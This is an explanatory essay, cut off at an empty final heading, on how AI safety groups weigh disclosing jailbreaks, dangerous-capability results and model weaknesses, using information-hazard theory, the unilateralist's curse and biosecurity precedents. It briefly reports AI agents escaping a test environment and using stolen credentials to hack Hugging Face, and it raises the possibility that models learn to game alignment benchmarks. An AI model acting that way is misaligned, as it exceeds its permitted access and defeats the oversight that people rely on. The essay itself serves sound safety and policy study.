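# How AI safety organizations share sensitive findings: jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and model weaknesses

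## What safety researchers find, and why sharing it is hard

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work involves deliberately looking for failures, such as by attacking a model's safeguards or testing whether the model could help someone build a weapon, so that problems are found before they cause harm. The results help companies fix their models and governments write rules. Some of these results would also help an attacker or a competitor, or embarrass the company concerned, so whoever holds them has to decide whom to tell.

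Researchers can lose their jobs if their employer thinks they got that decision wrong. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

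### Four kinds of sensitive finding

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a cinema's chatbot might be told never to reveal how a film ends, and a customer might find a phrasing that gets it to do so. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Universal jailbreaks are not rare, even in frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models it examined.

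A dangerous-capability result shows whether, and how far, a model could help cause large-scale harm, so reassuring results count too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published one that anyone can safely read. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written about AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

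Researchers also find weaknesses in a model's behavior, or in the methods people use to watch it. In July 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment. The agents used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, because its servers held information that would help them finish a task. Tests can have weaknesses too. Companies report how their models score on alignment benchmarks, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

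Safety researchers also learn things that would speed up AI development, since they study how companies train models and how much of the research the models now do. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers." METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

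Companies handle this material through more than one channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, runs an agreement for sharing findings among members. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the agreement's categories as vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats (such as information about likely attackers) and "capabilities of concern." There is no separate category for know-how that would speed up a rival's work, which is unsurprising given that the members compete.

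### The parties and what they stand to lose

Developers are usually the only ones who can fix the models they train, so they benefit from hearing about flaws early. They also benefit when rivals publish their safety work. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, writes that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly through public papers and reports, because sharing details privately is socially and legally hard.

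Admitting that an outside attack succeeded can embarrass a company that likes to boast of withstanding them. It also carries a legal risk, because a written record of a danger might later help someone suing the company to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this legal risk gives companies a reason to leave reports of jailbreaks unanswered. The incentive is real, but silence is weak evidence of it, since an overworked safety team would leave reports unanswered too. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

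Evaluators test models or safety practices from outside the developer. They need credibility, which they earn by publishing their evidence. Cotra argues that if an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a general verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or friendly. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer might not invite back an evaluator that publishes too freely. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what even these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

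Holding secrets also makes an evaluator a target, so each additional organization that holds a finding is another place from which it can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026 and ran up charges on it. In May, attackers methodically probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information and counts both episodes as near-misses.

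Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of the state. Findings help them assess risk without relying on a company's word, and give them a basis for requiring fixes by a deadline. But companies volunteer much of the information these institutes receive. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if a private briefing automatically triggers a legal duty to report. That argument clearly serves developers' interests, but it plausibly describes how their lawyers would behave.

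Some nonprofits are also evaluators, including METR and FAR.AI, which Gleave runs and which tests models for many developers before release. Others do research or press for new policy. Publishing brings nonprofits influence but can strain their relations with the companies whose models they study. Independent researchers have the least protection. A published finding earns them credit and sometimes a job, but probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation.

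People outside AI companies bear much of the risk. Cotra notes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain far less than company employees from moving fast. She expects that safety standards would balance safety and speed differently if these scientists had the evidence they need to help write them.

### Information hazards

The vocabulary for this comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." He set aside the harm done by lies and errors.

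Bostrom named several dozen types of information hazard, of which a handful matter here. Some describe the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific data that could enable harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that could enable harm even without details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a capable team to develop one, and so may the news that somebody has succeeded.

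An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility, even one already in print. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm, so pointing out a promising one shortens the search for the best. If public debate dwells on defending against engineered viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore an incomplete defense of publishing it. Secrecy can also draw attention, however, because people infer that hidden information is valuable. *Spycatcher*, by Bostrom's account a rather dull book, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

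Other types describe who gets hurt. An enemy hazard is information that strengthens someone hostile. A firm faces an intellectual property hazard when a competitor might obtain its know-how, and an embarrassment hazard when unflattering facts might come out. The broadest type is the development hazard, in which progress in a field creates new powers that can cause harm no matter who holds them.

The AI industry has since adopted the term. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* cites information hazards as the reason for keeping some planned safety tools from the public. But calling something an information hazard does little to settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He added that policies restricting information have often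 served special interests.

### Danger, trade secrets and reputation

Three different motives for secrecy are often all described as safety. Publishing a finding might endanger the public, reveal commercial secrets, or make somebody look bad. In Bostrom's terms, these are enemy, intellectual property and embarrassment hazards, and they justify very different degrees of secrecy.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

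Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it matters a great deal, and argue that the confidentiality agreements attached to jailbreak bounties do more for the companies' image than for public safety. Their best evidence is that Anthropic's program forbids participants to disclose even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, unless the company consents. Danger can explain only part of this rule. A jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's, but then the finder ought to warn the other company, and the agreements leave it unclear whether the finder may.

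Wanting to avoid embarrassment is sometimes reasonable. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Safety teams may also need privacy to test ideas that could turn out to be wrong. This supports keeping drafts and discussions private, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding results.

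The case of Claude Fable 5 involved all three motives. In 2026 the US government shut down access to this Anthropic model days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak that made it help with cyberattacks. Details of the technique could have helped attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them until a fix was in place. The shutdown took a new product off the market, and a full account of the flaw might have shown rivals how Anthropic's safeguards worked. It was also a public humiliation for the company. Anthropic afterwards opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement, but kept its program for biological, chemical and nuclear risks closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another possible explanation is that biological knowledge stays dangerous longer than a software flaw does. The public record does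 not show which consideration weighed more.

Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are just as hard to classify. Information that "could accelerate other AI developers" counts as a trade secret if the worry is that Anthropic will lose its lead, or as a development hazard if the worry is that everyone will build powerful AI too quickly. A reader who can't see the redacted text can't tell which applies.

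### Comparison with pathogens and software bugs

AI researchers have borrowed most of their ideas about disclosure from computer security. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a security term for telling the software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that disclosure practices that work for software may not suit AI, and compared software with fields where defenses are harder to find, such as biology.

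Software bugs are the easy case because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. A result about a dangerous virus may have no such remedy; Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, for which no vaccine existed. Researchers disagree about how fixable AI weaknesses are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) say in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and that more than a decade of work has made little progress against images altered to fool an image classifier. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, leaves open whether anyone can "patch" a model at all.

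Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend separating a class of weakness from each particular attack that exploits it. A company can block the attack a researcher reported while its model remains vulnerable to others in the same class. Chipmakers have a similar problem with Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that has no general cure. A dangerous capability is even less like a bug. The knowledge of biology that worries an evaluator also makes a model useful to a biologist, so the developer can put safeguards around it or withhold the model, but has no faulty code to correct.

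Findings about one AI system can also apply to others, whereas an ordinary software bug affects only the programs that contain the faulty code. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on systems for reporting AI flaws, notes that some vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers at once, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar point about failures that pass along the supply chain. Telling only one company about a flaw may therefore leave its competitors' users exposed.

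AI findings go out of date much faster than biological ones. The published genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are as accurate now as when scientists posted them. A software bug matters until users install the patch. An AI result describes a particular model, and developers replace models every few months. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to July 15. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while." Reassuring results go out of date soonest, because a model's successors can probably help with any dangerous task it could, and may be able to help with others.

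Whether anyone can recall a flawed model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can add a safeguard for every user at once or switch the model off, as happened with Fable 5. Once the developer has released them for download, as Meta did with Llama 3.3, it cannot change the copies. In this respect, released weights are more like a published genome than like software, which a company can update for its customers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that developers cannot mitigate vulnerabilities in such models after release. For flaws that nobody can patch, especially those in open models, they suggest longer periods of private notice and coordination among more parties.

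## How to weigh disclosure against secrecy

Someone who finds a new jailbreak, or evidence that a model could help people build a weapon, can publish in full, stay silent, tell only the developer, publish the conclusion without the method, share details with a few vetted researchers, or wait. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise biologists to choose whichever option most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. That choice depends on who could misuse the finding, who could use it for defense, how soon others would discover it, and whether disclosure can be undone.

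### Questions for whoever holds a finding

A finding is most dangerous when it reaches people who could use it but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe say these people are in the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. An intelligence agency may already know a jailbreak, while many other people could do nothing harmful with the answers it unlocks. A skilled attacker can rebuild code from a paper's description, so releasing the code mainly helps less skilled attackers. Releasing a model's weights mainly helps those who can't afford to train one. Publishing an idea without the code therefore still hinders less skilled attackers, at least until somebody else writes the code.

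A common defense of publishing a finding is that any expert could have worked it out. Lewis and colleagues accept this when the only plausible attackers are few and sophisticated, since they probably know it already. When there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an obvious insight can be risky, because most of them would never have thought of it. The defense is particularly weak for a working jailbreak, since copying a prompt takes no skill.

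Most serious attacks require several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to obtain is the most dangerous to disclose. That piece may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. Information is also more hazardous when it makes up for something attackers lack. A report that names a public model able to coach novices through difficult laboratory work is therefore more dangerous than one that gives a model's score on a biology exam.

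The worst plausible outcome matters too. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. Lewis and colleagues think publishing that result needed a stronger justification than publishing details of a new toxin, because a toxin is more likely to become a weapon of terror than to cause a global catastrophe.

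A finding helps defenders only if it is new to them and they can act on it. When a jailbroken model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can do the most, so a private report provides much of the defensive benefit and gives attackers nothing. Dangerous-capability results have a wider audience, since governments and health agencies may need to prepare. Sometimes the same details help both sides. In the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers, for example, secrecy would have hindered attackers but also the people watching for natural outbreaks.

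If others will soon make the same discovery, secrecy only delays its spread, and for less time than it used to. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI agents can find the same software flaws cheaply and independently. Attackers can also turn a patch into a working attack within hours, instead of days or weeks. But even a short delay may give a developer enough time to add a safeguard. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group will publish soon anyway, because every group could say the same. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

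Nobody can reliably take a publication back, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which grades AI systems on how well they resist jailbreaks, treated every disclosure decision as irreversible. It also judged material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. It published an overall grade for each system but withheld the results for particular attacks and hazards. Child-safety experts told the benchmark's makers that the detailed results on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to it. The makers expect to publish those results once they can give margins of error.

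Trying to suppress a finding after its release may only draw more attention to it, as the attempt to ban *Spycatcher* did. This favors waiting when in doubt, because whoever holds a secret can still publish it later. Lewis and colleagues likewise regard uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm if an attack succeeds because defenders never heard about a flaw.

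### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people can misjudge these questions, and the danger grows when several people have the same finding. Suppose ten research groups discover the same universal jailbreak. If nine decide it is too dangerous to publish but the tenth posts it, the nine groups' restraint does not keep it secret.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this is a general problem. When each of several people can take an action alone, it will happen too often, because the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. This is true even if they all want what is best for everyone and their judgments are unbiased on average. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

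The arithmetic is simple. Suppose releasing a finding would do more harm than good, and each of *n* groups independently has probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. Each group holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.05, the chance of a mistaken release is 5% with one group, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

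These figures assume that the groups err independently, which is doubtful in a field as small as AI safety, where people read the same papers and consult the same experts. If all twenty groups copied one adviser, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to 5%. If they followed four independent advisers, it would be 19%. Correlation makes it less likely that one group acts against the rest, but it also makes agreement less reassuring. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, so what looks like a broad consensus is one person's view.

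Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The obvious one is for holders of a finding to consult each other and share their reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. But holders may not know who the others are, and explaining the finding may spread the hazard. In AI, a holder can often get useful advice by describing what a jailbreak makes possible without revealing how it works.

Someone who cannot consult the others who have a finding can set a higher bar for releasing it. They should imagine that they are the most optimistic person in that group and ask whether release would still seem wise. In the paper's model, a person who alone has the finding should release it whenever the expected benefits outweigh the harms. If four people have it, each should release it only if the net benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

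The remaining remedy is to defer to the group, either by following an existing institution's rules or by holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each holder can act only if they think most of the others would agree. Holders can defer without changing their minds, and the paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar. In the model, majority voting did nearly as well as perfect knowledge. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removed the bias toward acting.

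Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that many advances came from people who ignored their peers. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

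Who gets a vote on disclosure matters at least as much for AI companies. The theory of the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone involved wants the common good, but a company's managers also have a stake in whether a flaw in its product becomes public. The curse is a good reason to consult widely before publishing a jailbreak that attackers could use, but not to let those managers suppress a finding that would merely embarrass them.

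### Vetoes

Requiring every reviewer's consent keeps one overly optimistic reviewer from publishing a dangerous finding, but it also lets any one reviewer block publication. Suppose a finding is useful and safe to release, and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous. If any reviewer can veto it, a panel of ten will suppress it 40% of the time, and a panel of twenty 64%. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as a form of the unilateralist's curse in which one person's mistake blocks an action instead of causing it. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

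Majority voting reduces both kinds of mistake. The table shows the chance of each mistake when three independent reviewers are each wrong 5% of the time.

| Rule | Harmful finding released | Safe finding suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can release it | 14% | 0.01% |
| All reviewers must consent | 0.01% | 14% |
| The majority decides | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Reviewers can reconsider a finding they wrongly suppressed, but they cannot recall one they wrongly released. Letting a single reviewer veto release might therefore make sense for a finding that could contribute to a pandemic, while for an ordinary jailbreak it would probably suppress too much. A deadline or a right of appeal would limit the harm from wrongful vetoes. Choosing reviewers who think differently would also help, since a majority vote loses its advantage if they all share the same mistaken assumption.

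A veto on publication also binds only the people who accept it. Another group with the same finding can still publish it, and then the veto has delayed the cautious group's defenders without keeping the finding secret.

### Does publication help attackers more in AI?

After OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, other teams published similar text generators and defended doing so with arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than software. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

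Detecting AI-generated material only partly solves this. Attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. The team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, found that the articles their detector missed at first were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained it on many new examples. Screening telephone calls for fake voices would also require surveillance and produce false alarms. Defenders are also often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they learn less from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and holding laboratories to account.

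Their argument is strong for a dangerous-capability result that would help attackers but suggests no defense. It is weaker for a jailbreak that a developer can block on its own servers, unless the jailbreak also works on downloaded models.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, defend the security community's preference for openness. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they argue that relying on secrecy gives people a false sense of security, and that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Their best example is anonymized data. Despite earlier warnings, organizations posted supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, and took the risk seriously only after researchers published ways to identify the people in them. This is good evidence that a public demonstration can change behavior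 when a private warning would not.

Hall and colleagues point out that security researchers have overwhelmingly supported developing encrypted messaging, even though criminals use it as well as dissidents and journalists. They add that the right decision depends on the context. The comparison does little to justify posting a working jailbreak, because a jailbreak doesn't protect anyone the way encryption protects dissidents.

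Publishing attacks does not guarantee that defenses will follow. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by more than two to one. Zhang attributes this partly to reviewers expecting a defense to withstand everything, while an attack needs to work only once. The count misses defenses that companies keep private, so it probably overstates the imbalance.

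Researchers have not settled whether AI favors attackers overall. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) agreed with the direction of Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion but called it tentative, partly because better defenses might appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats the question as open, though it cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

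Recent experiments also complicate the assumption that software is easy to defend. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software with flaws whose solutions were not public. The agents scored better at repair in two of the five environments and better at attack in the other three. The balance also depended on the agent. On a separate set of 209 publicly disclosed flaws, one agent exploited 201 and repaired 178, while another exploited 161 and repaired 175, although the second agent's difference could be due to chance. After defenders had stopped an initial exploit, another one still worked in 92 of 524 checks, though some of those checks may have caught unfinished repairs. The experiment compared the agents' skill at each task and did not test whether publishing a flaw helps attackers or defenders more, but the results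 suggest that no general rule about AI will settle that question.

Giving defenders a head start may work better than choosing between openness and secrecy. Landolt and colleagues modeled a contest in which an AI company decides when attackers and defenders get its new model. Defenders have more to do because they must test a patch and wait for users to install it, so attackers come out ahead if both sides get the model at the same time. In this contest, giving defenders early access worked better than either releasing the model publicly right away or withholding it from everyone. The result depends on attackers not getting the model early, and on a panel of language models' estimates of each side's abilities.

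Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives this idea some support. In April 2026, the program gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large US firms in the program with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not join. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but much of that drop came from the many unexploited flaws added to the total.

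The program had drawbacks for those it excluded. Independent researchers who had previously studied only the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' software. Firms in China and Russia did not get the extra protection. The study is decent evidence that a head start helps defenders find software flaws. But Anthropic chose the participants, and Mosk had no comparison in which everybody received the model, so the study cannot show that restricted access worked better than public release. It also provides little evidence about biology, where defenders may have nothing to patch.

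### What secrecy costs

In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no treatment, but Lewis and colleagues point out that this also left few laboratories able to develop one. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria that made the toxin, they found that it resembled known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Secrecy had left the mistake unchecked, but only a few more laboratories needed samples to correct it, so limited sharing can provide much of the benefit of openness.

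Secrecy also makes people repeat each other's work. After the mousepox paper, stories circulated about other researchers who had quietly destroyed virus stocks when their experiments produced alarming results. If those stories are true, each laboratory had to discover the danger itself, and a less careful one might have missed it. The Australian government thought publication was safer partly for this reason. AI companies face a milder version of this risk when their safety teams spend weeks finding a weakness that a rival already knows how to fix.

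The harms of secrecy are easy to underestimate. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects that aim to improve the long-term future, summarizes an essay arguing that the gains from secrecy are visible immediately while the losses build up slowly, because outside experts can't point out flaws and people inside are more likely to settle technical disputes through office politics. Nonlinear notes that the essay has no examples, and that private companies develop products in secret without obviously failing. However, a company learns that its product is bad when customers stop buying it, whereas it may not learn that a safety claim is mistaken until there is an accident.

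Outsiders can't contest a safety claim if they can't see the evidence for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a "disclosure ladder" that separates evidence from material that would make misuse easier. At one level, researchers share model weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who can try to replicate the result. At another, they publicly register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk falls. Registration lets readers know that evidence is missing, but only the vetted outsiders can test the claim. If the company making the claim also chooses those outsiders, everyone else still has to trust its choice.

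## Review before publication

Researchers who have spent a year on a project are poorly placed to decide whether it is too dangerous to publish. In a publication review, people who did not do the work help decide, before release, whether it should come out in full, in part or not at all. Biology journals have tried such reviews since 2003, so most of the evidence about how well they work comes from those journals.

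### How a review works

At a journal, a review may start when the author, a peer reviewer or an editor notices a possible danger. Governments sometimes use a list instead, which is quick to apply but misses any danger that isn't on it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2012 US policy under which funding agencies gave extra scrutiny to research on any of 15 pathogens and toxins if the work might have one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily.

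A general definition covers more but is harder to apply. US officials define dual-use research of concern as legitimate life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce something others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), Imperiale and Casadevall concluded that most scientists, reviewers and editors are not equipped to make that prediction. Both are microbiologists who served for nine years on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government.

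The editor then needs readers who understand both the science and how somebody might abuse it. Such people are scarce, and the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that editors had no systematic way to ask US government experts about a worrying manuscript. The advisory board's framework covers whether and how soon someone could misuse the information, whether it exposes a weakness in public health defenses, and how the public might misunderstand the work.

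After the review, the editor can publish the paper as it stands, delay it, remove the harmful details, print a commentary alongside it, or reject it. A rejected author can still try another journal. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, describes a meeting at which editors discussed whether to contact an author's institution about a paper they had rejected as dangerous. Many advised against it unless the author had committed fraud or plagiarism.

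Review before publication happens at the end of a project, when researchers have usually told other people what they found. Harris (2016), a security scholar who testified to the National Academies, listed the ways that results get out earlier, including funding proposals, emails, conference talks and online posts. Biologists also increasingly post their papers as preprints, before peer review. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022) cites an analysis in which only 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting a paper. By this stage researchers also need the publication for their careers, and will resist a reviewer who wants to withhold it.

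### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. In 2011, two teams showed that a laboratory-altered form of the virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their results answered the important question of whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but the papers also contained details that might help someone make such a virus.

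Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, a study of the controversy. His team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both projects, then asked its biosecurity board for advice. In December, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers without certain details, which researchers with a legitimate need could receive privately. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) reports that the journals and authors agreed, although the board had no power to compel them. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government provide a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

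The government never found a workable way to pass on the details. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed and that no agency was willing to create one. US export controls were also an obstacle. They exempt fundamental research only if researchers share it openly, so removing the details from the papers could have meant obtaining a license before showing them to foreign scientists. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues write in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013) that the board eventually learned it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A 1985 presidential directive likewise provided only for open publication or classification. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that classifying the papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in an unclassified setting.

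In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February, the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva where the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their claims. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

The US government asked the board to review the papers again. On March 29 and 30, its members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and were due to receive a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

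NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the wild virus. They also worried that withholding the details would damage cooperation between countries on pandemic flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper contained directly usable information and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit much from it. The two sides also disagreed about whether his experiments had produced viruses that were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Most members thought they had not, while the dissenters thought they appeared to have done so.

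Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the meeting had been stacked in favor of publication (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, rejected the charge, and an official there replied that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012).

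*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2. The Dutch government held up Fouchier's under its export-control law until he received a license, and *Science* published it in June.

### Problems of review and problems of timing

Some of these problems would have arisen no matter when the board met. Its members had the same manuscripts and heard the same presentations, but still split two to one over whether Fouchier's paper was dangerous. The board also recommended a form of release before anyone had checked whether it was possible. Anyone who recommends removing details from a paper needs to know who will hold them, who may see them and whether the law allows that arrangement.

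The reversal is weak evidence that the board's first decision was wrong. Within four months, the authors revised their papers, the members received new evidence, and redaction turned out impractical. Any of these might have changed votes. The official findings emphasize the scientific reasons, while Berns emphasized the practical one.

The timing caused other problems. By the time the board first voted, the viruses existed and a conference audience had heard about them. If reviewers had read the proposals instead, they could have asked for a safer experiment or decided in advance who would see the details. The board wanted earlier review, and the National Academies concluded in 2017 that intervening early is likely to be more effective than waiting until publication.

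Early screening need not be burdensome. Holtcamp describes a study in which reviewers read 3,444 progress summaries sent to NIH and initially flagged 2.9% for possible dual uses. In another study, reviewers initially flagged 1.6% of 734 registration documents as possible research of concern, but on closer inspection found nothing that anyone could readily use to harm the public. However, early review can't catch unexpected results, so projects need a second check when those come in. For example, the Australian scientists who made mousepox more lethal were trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents.

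Redaction is possible if the authors want it. The researchers who withheld the botulinum toxin's sequence in 2013 had raised the security concern themselves, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its requirement that authors deposit sequences in a public database. Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision and knew of no earlier redaction for security reasons in a life-science journal. But they asked who would count as a responsible scientist and when the secrecy would end.

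In 2012, *Nature*'s editors decided that, as a general policy, they would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that redaction would hinder peer review and later research, and asked how a university laboratory could keep such information confidential.

### What journals have found

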